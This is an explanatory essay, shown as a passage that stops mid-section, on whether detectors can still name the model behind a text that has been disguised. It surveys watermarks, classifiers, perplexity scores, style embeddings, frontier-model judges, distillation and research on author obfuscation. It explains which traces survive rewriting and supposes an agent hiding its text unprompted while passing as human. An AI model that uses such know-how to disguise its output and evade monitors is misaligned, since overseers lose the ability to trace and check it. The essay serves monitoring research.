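# Can monitors still identify a model's text when the model is trying to hide it?

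## What does it mean to identify a model's text, and to hide it?

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They differ in the words, sentence structures and comma placement they favor. These habits emerge from training without anyone designing them, and a pattern of such habits is called a *fingerprint*. Identifying a model's text means using the fingerprint in a passage to work out what produced it. The idea is much older than language models. *Stylometry* identifies an author from measurable writing habits, such as the use of function words ("of", "upon", "while"), punctuation and sentence length. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used it in the 1960s to settle who wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*, and in 1996 it helped link the Unabomber's manifesto to Theodore Kaczynski.

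Authors who know about stylometry can write to evade it, and so can people who use language models. *Obfuscation* means changing a text's style so that nobody recognises its author, while keeping its meaning. Whether identification still works against obfuscation has no single answer, partly because people mean quite different things by "identify" and "hide".

### What a monitor may want to know

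A monitor here is anyone who has a text and wants to know its source, such as a platform's moderators, a laboratory's security team, or a fraud investigator. Monitors often have no evidence besides the text itself.

The broadest question for monitors is whether a human or an AI model wrote a text, and answering it is called *detection*. If they conclude that an AI did, they may also try to determine which model, model family or laboratory the text came from, which is *model attribution*. *Every Step Counts* (2025) describes a similar progression in the research, from telling human authors apart, to telling humans from machines, to naming the model "or even which version" of it.

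*AICD Bench* (2026), a test collection for AI-written computer code, argues for identifying only a model's family (all the GPT models, say, or all the Claude models) rather than its exact version, because the number of deployed models keeps growing and a separate signature for each becomes impractical. A system can also be tested on family alone, using versions it hasn't seen. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues trained their system on the oldest of four versions in each family and tested it on the three later ones, so it could name the right family for a model that wasn't in its training data.

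*Agent attribution* links the behaviour of an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps, with tools such as a browser or an email account) to the account or operator that deployed it. Style alone is rarely enough to do this, since thousands of customers may be running the same model with much the same fingerprint. Monitors usually need other evidence, such as a provider's logs.

When a model disguises its writing, a monitor may be able to tell that a model wrote the text but not which one. For example, a passage may lose every habit that marks it as Claude's while a detector still clearly classifies it as machine-made. That result is enough for a platform that only wants to remove bots, but an investigator who wants to know which lab to contact would also need to identify the model.

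### Closed lists and open ones

Most attribution systems pick from a list of candidates. ATLAS, built by Ko and colleagues, adapts a language model separately to each of five model families, measures how probable each token of the text is under each adapted version, and names the family with the highest overall score. Because one family always scores highest, ATLAS will name GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama even when DeepSeek's model or a novelist wrote the text.

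That is a *closed* candidate list. Guessing gets one in five right, and the reported accuracy measures how well the system tells the candidates apart, assuming one of them wrote the text. An *open* list also allows the answer "none of these". In practice, monitors nearly always face an open list, because new models keep arriving, companies train private variants, and people still write things themselves.

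A monitor that can answer "none of these" needs a threshold that the best match must reach to be accepted. With a threshold, the monitor can wrongly reject the true source because the text looks a bit unlike its usual output, which is the kind of text that disguise produces. To evade a monitor that must choose from a closed list, the hider has to make some other family score higher than the true one. On an open list, it is enough to lower the true family's score below the threshold. A closed-list study may well overstate how well a monitor would resist disguise in use.

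### Why not just read a watermark?

A *watermark* is a signal that a provider deliberately embeds in text as the model generates it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which a model could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Ordinarily, a random number decides between them. A watermarking system derives that randomness from a secret key and the few preceding words. Either word fits, so the reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the passage's word choices match it and work out how likely it is that Claude was involved.

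A fingerprint gives weaker evidence than a watermark. In their survey of the field, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that verifiers check a watermark against a key and a fingerprint by its similarity to reference samples, which gives a probability but no cryptographic guarantee. They also rightly criticize the field's inconsistent terminology. Some papers use "fingerprinting" for secret trigger-and-response pairs that a developer deliberately trains into a model. Those are better called *inserted fingerprints*, and they have more in common with watermarks.

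Universal, robust watermarks would solve much of the problem of disguised text, but a monitor will often have no watermark to read, even though watermarking is spreading. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) gives the start dates as 2 August 2026 for newly launched systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market.

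Some model text is never watermarked. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks on its current models worldwide, but OpenAI uses them more narrowly. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT text gets a watermark by default only in the EU, and that business customers using OpenAI's API get one only if they turn it on. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and because they control how it generates text, they can leave the watermark out.

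Sometimes a text carries a watermark that the monitor cannot check. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their detectors to approved organisations. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI employee who proposed an early watermarking scheme in 2022, said he was "disappointed" at the lack of effective detection tools for the public (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Each key also detects only one provider's text. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies hosting the same open model, each with its own key. Someone checking a suspicious post would have to query a hundred separate systems.

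Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and Rijo reports in a headline that detection of OpenAI's watermark fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. A missing watermark is therefore very little evidence that a model didn't write the text. Even when the watermark survives, it doesn't identify the user or distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Where the watermark can't settle the question, a monitor has to rely on the fingerprint.

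### Counting the errors

A detector usually gives each text a score, and the monitor flags texts that score above a chosen threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the share of texts not from the target source that the monitor flags. The *false-negative rate* is the share of texts from the target source that it misses.

Suppose a detector scores nine texts from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more machine-like. Four are by an AI model and score 95, 80, 70 and 40. Five are by people and score 75, 50, 30, 20 and 10. With the threshold at 60, the monitor flags three of the four AI texts and misses one, a false-negative rate of 25%. It also flags one of the five human texts, the one that scored 75, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 78 clears that human text, but the monitor then also misses the AI text that scored 70, and the false-negative rate rises to 50%.

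*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs. The AI texts at 95 and 80 score above all five human texts, the one at 70 scores above four, and the one at 40 scores above three. The AI text scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank AI texts as *more* human than the human ones, which a good disguise can cause.

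AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they are in practice. It stayed at 0.85 in the example whichever threshold the monitor chose, and it averages over thresholds that produce too many false positives to be usable. A platform that screens a million human posts at a false-positive rate of 20% wrongly flags 200,000 of them, and at 1% it still wrongly flags 10,000. Liu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how much model text a method catches at a fixed maximum false-positive rate.

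The same two rates apply to attribution, where the monitor tries to identify text from one particular model. If the monitor is meant to detect Claude's text, then a text written by GPT or by a person is a false positive when the monitor labels it "Claude".

### Who does the hiding

The most obvious party to hide a model's text is the operator, the person or company running the model. Operators choose the model, write its standing instructions, and can edit its output before anyone else sees it. If the model's weights are open, they can also train it further. Some can test drafts on the detector they expect to face, which gives them a considerable advantage.

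A separate tool called a *humanizer* may do the hiding, by rewriting AI text so that detectors take it for human writing. The question "which model wrote this?" then arguably has two right answers, and a monitor could identify the rewriter instead of the original author.

A model may also hide its own text because someone told it to write like a teenager or a rival model. No second system edits the text, so how well it is hidden depends on how far the model can depart from its usual way of writing when asked.

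Finally, a model might hide its text without being asked. For example, an agent that passes for a person to finish a task might try to write less like a machine. It would need some idea of which habits give it away and enough control to suppress them, probably without a detector to practise on. Experiments with models instructed to hide their text provide evidence about whether an agent could do this, but much weaker evidence about whether it would.

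Research mostly considers the first two cases. Liu and colleagues write of an "adaptive adversary" and insist that any security test should specify what that adversary knows and can do. This seems right, since a result against a casual user may not hold against someone with the detector on their own machine. Liu and colleagues also list paraphrasing both as an ordinary, benign change and as an attack. A person who runs an honest draft through a translation or polishing tool may remove its fingerprint without meaning to, so a missing fingerprint does not show an intention to deceive.

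### Getting away, and framing someone else

Hiding can have two goals. *Source evasion* succeeds when the monitor no longer assigns the text to its true source. *Impersonation* succeeds only when the monitor assigns it to a specific other author or model.

If a monitor with the five-family list labels a Claude text as Llama's or Mistral's, source evasion has worked, but impersonation has failed if the hider wanted the text to pass as Gemini's. Impersonation is harder because the hider has to remove one model's habits from the text and add another's. On an open list, the text must also match the victim closely enough to clear the threshold. Successful impersonation also does a different kind of damage, because it puts the blame on a specific victim.

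The survey by Liu and colleagues ties both goals to the error rates above:

- evasion success = 1 − true-positive rate = the false-negative rate on disguised texts
- forgery success = the false-positive rate on forged texts, with the victim as the sought source

When a detector only labels text "AI" or "human", evading identification and passing as another author are nearly the same goal. A text that escapes the "AI" label passes as human, though not as any particular human. Success against detectors therefore shows that a humanizer can evade them, but not that anyone could use it to forge the style of a named model or person.

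### Two facts to ask of every result

If a study reports that a disguise cut a detector's accuracy from 99% to 60%, readers need to know whether the detector had been trained on examples of that disguise before they can interpret the drop. A *retrained detector* has been trained on such examples, unlike an unprepared one.

An unprepared detector can fail simply because the text is unfamiliar. ATLAS's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 74.3% when the subject area, prompt style and model version were all new to it, even though nobody in that experiment was trying to hide the source. So when an unprepared detector fails on disguised text, the disguise may have removed the traces of the source, or only changed them into a form the detector was not trained to recognize. Retraining the detector on disguised text helps distinguish these cases. If accuracy recovers, the traces were still there. If it does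 not, they may be gone, or that method may be unable to detect them.

The two figures apply at different stages. The unprepared result is closer to what a monitor gets when a new disguise first appears. The retrained result is closer to what it gets later, if it can collect examples and the hider keeps using the same disguise. A detector trained on one humanizer's output may do no better against the next humanizer.

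The other fact is how much text the detector saw. Each word choice gives a little evidence about the source, and the evidence adds up. Rijo's report on OpenAI's watermark illustrates how quickly, although a watermark is a different signal from a fingerprint. On psychology passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. Ko and colleagues tested fingerprints on passages of 90 to 220 words, but many of the comments and chat replies an agent writes to strangers are much shorter.

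## What in a text gives away the model that wrote it?

A model's fingerprint is made up mostly of small habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared five chat models from 2024. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly" or "below is", while Claude tended to refer back to the request with "according to the text". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four, and more of its answers had no headings or bold type. Plenty of people and other models also write "certainly", so a monitor has to combine many such habits.

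A monitor can try to identify the model that wrote a text in four main ways. It can train a classifier on samples from each candidate model, measure how predictable the text is to a language model, compare the text's style with known samples, or ask a frontier model which model wrote it. Each method needs different inputs, which matters a lot once someone disguises the text.

### Training a classifier

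To build a classifier, the monitor sends the same questions to every candidate model, labels each answer with the model that wrote it, and trains a neural network to predict the label from the text. It then tests the network on answers it left out of the training.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether an answer came from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

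Several older networks, including BERT from 2018, also passed 90%, and a simple statistical model that only counted words and word pairs reached 85.5%, so the result doesn't depend on one particular network. It doesn't depend much on the prompts either. In a test with four smaller open-weight models, classifiers trained on one collection of prompts still scored between 88% and 99% on another.

Telling apart models from the same family is much harder. Accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The two middle sizes were especially alike, and a classifier choosing between them was right only 63.1% of the time. This supports the argument in *AICD Bench* for identifying a model's family rather than its exact version.

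Some of the fingerprint seems to come from post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sun and colleagues could tell the four smaller models apart with 96.3% accuracy after post-training and 87.3% before it, although the post-trained and raw models answered different kinds of prompt. They could also tell one Qwen model from its raw version with 96.8% accuracy. A company that trains an open-weight model further may therefore change its fingerprint without meaning to. The settings that control how randomly a model picks its words matter far less. A classifier trying to tell which of two such settings had produced a text was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

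### Which traces survive a change of wording

To find out which features of a text identify the model that wrote it, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What they did to the text | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% |
| Removed punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| Also shuffled the words | 88.9% |
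| Also shuffled the letters | 39.1% |
| Kept only the formatting, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Had another model paraphrase it | 91.4% |
| Had another model translate it into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Had another model summarise it in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A classifier identified the model with 88.9% accuracy even after the words were shuffled, which destroys grammar and the order of ideas but leaves the word counts intact. Most of the identifying signal is therefore in the choice of words. Layout carries a separate signal, since a classifier given only the bullet points, headings and bold type, without the words, still reached 73.1%.

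Telling a model to drop the formatting doesn't remove the fingerprint either. Sun and colleagues asked the four smaller models for plain text without lists, bold or italics. The models complied, but accuracy in identifying them fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. When the models were instead limited to a single paragraph of 100 words, accuracy was 93.0%.

The paraphrase and translation results are more surprising, because a Chinese translation contains none of the original English words. Sun and colleagues conclude that part of the fingerprint is in the meaning, such as how much detail a model gives and which points it makes. This is plausible, but a translation probably also keeps the lists, paragraph breaks and relative length of the original. A one-paragraph summary loses most of that structure, and accuracy on summaries was far lower. The experiment can't show how much of the surviving signal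 came from meaning and how much from structure.

All of these results come from a retrained detector, which is their most important limitation as evidence about disguise. The classifier that scored 91.4% on paraphrased text had trained on thousands of paraphrased answers from each candidate model, produced by the same kind of rewriting. Ordinary paraphrasing therefore leaves plenty of traces, but these figures don't show how well a classifier would detect them without that training. The rewriting model (GPT-4o mini, for example) also wasn't told to hide anything.

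### Measuring how predictable the text is

A language model can also serve as a measuring instrument. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so a monitor can run a finished passage through the model and record how probable each actual token was. *Perplexity* turns those probabilities into one number for a passage of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

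If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the text's perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as if four tokens had been equally likely at each step. Models tend to write probable words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human text.

Perplexity alone is a poor detector because it depends on the subject as well as the writer. A model writing about a capybara with a degree in astrophysics will produce some improbable words, and a person writing a routine business letter will produce mostly probable ones. Two methods published in 2024 try to correct for this.

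Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, compares the text with what a model might have written in its place. At every position it keeps the preceding tokens as they are and considers all the tokens that the model could have put next. From these it works out the average log-probability μ that such alternatives would have over the whole passage, and their standard deviation σ. The score is:

score = (log p(text) − μ) / σ

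Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −210, while the alternatives average −240 with a standard deviation of 10. The passage scores 3, so its wording is unusually probable under the model and a machine probably wrote it. A passage on the same subject with a log-probability of −238 would score 0.2 and look more human. An odd subject lowers the probability of both the passage and its alternatives, so much of the subject's effect on the score cancels out.

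Binoculars, by Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models. It divides the log-perplexity of the text under one model by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. An unusual subject, such as a capybara in a story, raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if a machine wrote the text.

Neither method needs samples from the suspected model, which is useful when new models appear every month. But both only detect whether a text is machine-written. To identify which model wrote it, a monitor needs the text's probability under each candidate, and outsiders can seldom get full token probabilities from closed models such as Claude. Ko and colleagues' ATLAS gets around this by using its adapted models as stand-ins. Likelihood methods also depend only on how predictable the text is, so a model trying to hide can change its score directly by choosing less predictable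 words.

### Comparing styles as directions

A *style embedding* is a long list of numbers meant to describe how a passage is written. Developers train a network on many texts by known authors so that passages by the same author get more similar lists than passages by different authors. Rivera-Soto and colleagues published an influential version for human authors in 2021, and a monitor can treat a language model as one more author.

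The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures whether the arrows point the same way:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

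To attribute a text, the monitor embeds known samples from each candidate model, averages each model's embeddings, and picks the model whose average is most similar to the text's embedding. If no average reaches a minimum similarity, the monitor can answer "none of these". Adding a newly released model takes only a few samples of its writing, whereas the classifiers described above would need retraining.

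The main danger is that the embedding picks up topic as well as style. Two cooking blogs may look alike because both are full of recipes. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) addressed this problem in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* by training on different authors from the same online conversation. A developer can also train a model to raise or lower a cosine score.

### Asking a frontier model

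The simplest method is to paste the text into a frontier model and ask who wrote it. For years this was unreliable because models have no memory of what they have written. Teachers who asked ChatGPT whether it had written their students' essays were confidently and wrongly told that it had.

*AI Has an Eye for AI*, by the blogger n8programs, traces how models have improved at recognizing AI text. On 100 passages, half human and half AI, GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4.1 reached 71% in 2025, and by early 2026 the newest GPT and Claude models were above 90%. GPT-4 rose to 85% when the prompt included four labelled examples of each kind, so the older models probably lacked exposure to AI text more than ability. Newer models have trained on a web that is full of AI text.

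Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested the method on a much larger scale, using 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets for detection. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none.

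n8programs had found a false-positive rate of 4.59% for GPT-5.5, which is far too high for accusing anyone. But that test used only passages that had already fooled another model twice, and GPT-5.5 is older. Pangram supplied credits for both studies and one of its employees co-wrote the larger one, though a finding that general-purpose models match its product hardly serves its interests.

Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same 75 prompts. Five frontier models then had to name the model that wrote each text. They had no tools or samples, and could name any model.

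Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight labs' texts, Fable 5.2 was right 35% of the time, Opus 5.5 20% and Argon 12%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right only 59% of the time even for the three big labs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 29%, because both answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text.

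The 98% figure measures only how many of the big labs' texts the detectors caught. Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for 587 texts, and only half of them came from Anthropic. Its false-negative rate for Anthropic was under 1%, but its false-positive rate was about 13% for Anthropic and about 21% for OpenAI. On a platform where nearly all AI text comes from the three big labs, the answers would be right more often than in this test, where most of the models came from elsewhere. An investigator looking at one suspicious account doesn't know which of these situations applies.

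Models usually could not identify the exact version that wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of texts by the three oldest models, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab. This fits the idea that the method depends on exposure, because a new model's writing has had little time to spread online. But a lab's habits carry over between versions and languages. Opus 5.5 could name the right lab for two models released after it, and it was right for 98% of the big labs' opinion pieces in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish.

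Unlike a trained classifier, a frontier model can give reasons for its answer. The reasons for the big three labs were fairly consistent:

- **GPT** hedges its claims, admits gaps in the evidence and writes in aphorisms. It uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the Oxford comma.
- **Claude** treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly. It puts spaces around its dashes.
- **Gemini** piles up adjectives and clichés, invents named sources in news articles, and mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

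A model trying to hide could remove its punctuation habits with a search-and-replace, but changing how it builds an argument would take much more work. The reasons a model gives for identifying a text's author may not be what produced its answer, and some concern content more than style. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022. When it applied this argument to passages that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

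These results don't measure how well frontier models can name the lab behind a disguised text. The 34 models wrote at their default settings, and nobody asked them to disguise their writing. The detection test included 297 AI texts that imitate real authors, but the headline figures pool them with thousands of ordinary ones.

The paper's closest test of disguise used texts by human authors. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite them to make each author's style less recognisable while keeping the content. After rewriting, the share of texts whose author Opus 5.5 correctly named fell from 17% to 10% for a set of Reddit comments, from 41% to about 15% for a set of private peer reviews, and only from 35% to 31% for research papers.

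Applying these numbers to models would be risky. A research paper reveals its author through its subject and citations, which rewriting leaves unchanged. A language model writing to order has no research field or colleagues that could identify it, so more of its fingerprint may lie in the wording that a rewrite replaces. However, paraphrased text still contained plenty of signal for the classifiers that Sun and colleagues retrained.

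### When one model learns from another

Many of the wrong answers in the study by Desai and colleagues attributed other models' texts to Claude or GPT. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. They did the same with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and they attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. The likely reason is *distillation*, training one model on the output of another.

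Developers use distillation to copy a stronger model's skills cheaply. Usually, the "student" model learns to predict the next token in texts that the "teacher" wrote, and each training update makes the student slightly more likely to choose the same token as the teacher. This applies to the steps of a calculation as well as to an opening "certainly" or a missing comma. The fingerprint consists of such choices, so the student acquires it along with the skills.

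Sun and colleagues showed in two small experiments that the text a model was trained on mattered more for telling models apart than which model was trained. In the first, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 on the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, they trained two copies of a single Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

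There is good circumstantial evidence that this happened to Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% by K2.6, the two releases before K3, but for 0% of texts by K3. According to a US government advisory that Desai and colleagues cite, Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot was collecting Claude's output between May and July 2026, and K3 came out in July.

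Desai and colleagues considered two other explanations. One is that the detectors name Claude whenever they don't recognise a model. This does seem to happen, because the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits for most of the open-weight models' texts that they assigned to Claude. The exceptions were texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had the same dry wit and other habits as Claude's own.

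A stylometric comparison, which involved no judgement by a language model, gave the same result. It used the frequencies of 150 common words, plus 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. By this measure, two random halves of a single model's output are about 0.2 apart. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were only slightly farther from the nearest Claude model, at 0.21 to 0.24.

The other explanation is that all recent models are converging on the same dense prose. When Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing the effect of six measures of density, about half of Kimi K3's shift towards Claude disappeared, so convergence probably explains some of the resemblance. K3 was still closer to Claude than to any GPT or Gemini model.

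Distillation makes a match with Claude less useful in two ways. An investigator may mistake a text by Kimi K3 for Claude's and go to Anthropic, whose logs will contain no trace of it. And when Claude did write the text, the match is weaker evidence, because anyone can download K3 and produce something similar. Allowing the answer "none of these" helps little, since a text by K3 could easily be similar enough to pass as Claude's. K3's style came to resemble Claude's as a by-product of copying Claude's abilities, and a deliberate forger could copy the style itself. However, the detectors in this study had no samples of K3's writing to compare, so a classifier trained on text from both models might still find differences.

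## What has research on disguised human writing shown?

In the best-known experiment on disguised writing, *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked ordinary people to hide their style from three stylometric classifiers, and the classifiers did little better than guessing. Later work suggests that disguise is less effective than this result implies, partly because of how the experiment measured the drop in accuracy and partly because the classifiers had not been trained on disguised text.

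### Volunteers who changed their own style

Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 authors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each author submitted at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as essays and work reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, without advice on how to do so. In the second, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. The task took about an hour and paid three dollars, plus a two-dollar bonus for following the guidelines.

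The researchers trained the three classifiers on the authors' ordinary writing. The simplest used nine measures, such as average sentence length. Another used the words an author chooses when many synonyms are available. The most thorough used 557 features, most of them the frequencies of function words. Each classifier picked the author from a closed list of between 5 and 40 people. Accuracy reached over 95% on ordinary writing. On the obfuscated passages, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, and only the 557-feature classifier still did better than chance.

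To test impersonation, the researchers added McCarthy to the candidate authors. Depending on the classifier, up to 67% of the imitations were attributed to him, though the 557-feature classifier made this mistake only about half as often as the others. An earlier, smaller study, Brennan and Greenstadt's *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, had reported impersonation success rates of 68–91%.

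McCarthy was easy to imitate, though, because his style is distinctive and every other candidate's training samples were essays and reports. A third-person story in short, grim sentences was probably closer to his novel than to any other candidate's writing. Passing as one particular essayist out of 40 would be much harder.

Many of the volunteers said they hid their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and measurements showed shorter sentences and simpler words in both kinds of disguised text. Some volunteers disguised their style poorly. The classifiers tended to attribute other people's obfuscated passages to the same few authors, perhaps because those authors normally wrote plainly.

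Machine translation hid authors less well. The researchers translated passages by 12 earlier volunteers into German, Japanese or both, and then back into English. The synonym classifier's accuracy was 84.5% before translation and still 75% after Google had translated the text through both languages. The accuracy of two classifiers that used the nine simple measures fell from about 65% to between 44% and 59% after translation through one language. The process also mangled the text. Translation through both languages turned a line from *The Road*, "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever", into "You are dead, that there always is set".

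### What a control group changes

Brennan and colleagues had no control group, which matters a lot. They measured accuracy before disguise on participants' existing writing, where each person's samples often covered similar subjects, and accuracy after disguise on descriptions of a neighbourhood or a day. A classifier could therefore fail to identify someone only because the subject had changed, for example from economics to their neighbourhood.

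In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) first reran the analysis on the original texts and found the same steep drop. They then repeated the experiment with new writers, who all described their neighbourhood. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to obfuscate their style, imitate McCarthy, or write with no instruction about style.

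With ten candidates, where guessing gives 10%, the 557-feature classifier named the right author for only 36.6% of the passages by people who weren't disguising their writing. It was right for 14.0% of the obfuscated passages and 21.5% of the imitations. The same kind of classifier had been right 82.1% of the time on the original volunteers' existing writing, with 40 candidates. These were different people, so the comparison is rough, but a new subject and a new kind of task seem to make authors much harder to identify even when they aren't trying to hide. Ko and colleagues' ATLAS similarly lost 25 points on unfamiliar model text.

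Obfuscation still removed about 85% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and imitation removed a little over half. The groups were small (21 control writers, 27 obfuscators and 17 imitators), and in the original data imitation was more effective than obfuscation. Wang and colleagues suspect that imitating McCarthy is harder when the subject is a neighbourhood.

Translation hid authorship better than it had before. Translating text into Japanese and back removed about half of the classifier's advantage, nearly as much as imitation did. Google had switched to neural translation by then, and the translated text usually kept its meaning. It also kept some misspellings, such as "optomistic", and a habitual misspelling can identify its author more reliably than any function word.

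Experiments on disguised model text need the same kind of control. If researchers tell a model to disguise its writing in a teenager's diary, they should compare the result with an undisguised teenager's diary by the same model, not with its usual answers to questions.

### Hidden, faithful and readable

Anyone can hide an author by turning the text into nonsense, so a fair test has to score the text as well as the hiding. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, held a contest in automatic disguise from 2016 to 2018. PAN's *Author Masking* names three requirements for the software:

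- It is **safe** if forensic analysis of its output doesn't reveal the original author.
- It is **sound** if its output keeps the meaning of the original.
- It is **sensible** if its output reads well and doesn't attract attention.

Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, tested seven masking programs against 44 authorship verifiers, which are programs that decide whether the same person wrote two texts. A masking program earned points whenever it changed a verifier's correct answer of "same author" to "different authors", and it lost points for changing a wrong answer to a right one. The number of points depended on the verifier and the case:

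points = importance of the verifier × clarity of the case

A verifier's weight starts at 2 × accuracy − 1, so one that is right half the time has zero weight. Verifiers that make the same mistakes share their weight. A case's clarity is the weighted share of verifiers that got it right before masking, and fooling a verifier earns its weight times the case's clarity. If verifiers with 90% of the total weight got a case right before masking, fooling a verifier with 80% accuracy, whose mistakes are unlike any other's, earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 points. Fooling one with 55% accuracy earns 0.09.

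The winning program, by Castro and colleagues, simplifies sentences by rule and reached about 43% of the maximum score. A human assessor gave it 2–3 for readability, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), but judged that it had failed to keep the meaning. A program by Kocher and Savoy got the best marks for text quality because it hardly changed anything, which also meant it hid authors poorly. The assessor read only three texts closely for each program, so the grades are rough. Even so, it was fairly clear that the programs that hid authors somewhat well also damaged the text.

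### Leaving the rewriting to software

Researchers later built systems to avoid this trade-off. One is Mutant-X, which Mahmood and colleagues published in 2019 and others have since tried on AI text. It makes altered copies of a text by swapping in synonyms, and sometimes splices two copies together. It keeps the versions that lower an internal classifier's confidence in identifying the true author and stay close enough to the original meaning.

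*JAMDEC* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used a small language model, GPT2-XL, to write new sentences instead of swapping words. The method picks out the keywords of each sentence, generates many candidate sentences that contain them, and filters out those that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. On a grammar scale from 0 to 1, its output scored between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with between 0.44 and 0.57 for Mutant-X. In one sentence, Mutant-X changed an ex with a grudge who "can do" a lot of damage to an ex "holding a bitterness able ought a lot of damage".

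Whether JAMDEC or Mutant-X hid authors better depended on the classifier. On texts by ten of Brennan and colleagues' volunteers, JAMDEC lowered one classifier's score by 0.44 and Mutant-X lowered it by 0.10. Neither had much effect on a second classifier, and JAMDEC's rewriting slightly raised its score. The test had only 49 texts, so a difference of 0.03 is one or two texts. Still, a disguise that defeats one classifier may do nothing against another, and a hider often doesn't know which one the monitor uses.

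Both systems treat every author in much the same way, whereas *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the disguise to each author. It measures the author's writing on seven aspects of style, including formality, sarcasm and the use of function words. It then picks the aspects furthest from a group's average and steers a language model to rewrite the text towards that average. Choosing the aspects this way hid authorship 6% better on average than choosing them at random.

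The StyleRemix team measured hiding by the *drop rate*, the share of a classifier's accuracy that the disguise removes:

drop rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

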